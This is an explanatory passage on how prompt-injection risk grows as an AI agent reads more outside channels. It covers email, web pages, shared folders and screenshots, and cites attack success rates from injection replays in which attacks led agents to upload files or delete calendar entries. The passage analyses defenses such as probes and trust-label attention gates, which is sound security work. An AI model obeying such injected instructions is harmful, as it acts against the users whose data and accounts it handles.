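The first channel that carries outside content adds prompt injection risk unless the defense is perfect. If a model reads only what its user types, an outsider cannot give it instructions, so no such attack succeeds. If the model then gains access to email and 2% of attacks succeed, all of that risk comes from the new channel. Compared with a model that reads no outside content, an imperfect defense therefore can't make robustness to injection independent of the number of channels in the sense of "no added risk".

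The risk added by a second outside channel depends partly on who can write to it. For a model that already reads the user's email, a browsing tool might add little risk if everyone who could plant a malicious web page can also email the user. A folder that only the user's colleagues can edit exposes the model to fewer people, though they may know more about what would fool the model.

Success rates also differ across text channels and tasks. When the LLMail-Inject organizers replayed attacks against GPT-4o, 58% succeeded in the original email assistant and 37% in a coding agent that read the emails from a file. The organizers also tested versions that a language model had rewritten for other goals, which succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file and 45% at deleting calendar entries. These last two rates partly depend on how well the model rewrote the attacks.

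The gap can be much wider, as it was between the graphical interface and the restricted coding environment in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. We can't tell from such results how well any one defense carries over between channels, because commercial systems combine several. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company uses injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. A low attack success rate on one surface could come from the model's training, the probes, a second check behind them or limits on what the agent may do.

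For text, transfer is the most achievable of the three kinds of independence. Attention gates depend on a trust label rather than on a particular channel, so a developer who adds a new source of documents can give it the same label and reuse the gates. Screenshots, which many agents use to operate a browser or desktop, would be a harder test because the instruction arrives as an image. The software could label those positions as untrusted too, but Shilov and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B, which accept only text, so their results don't show whether gates trained on text would stop an instruction in an image.
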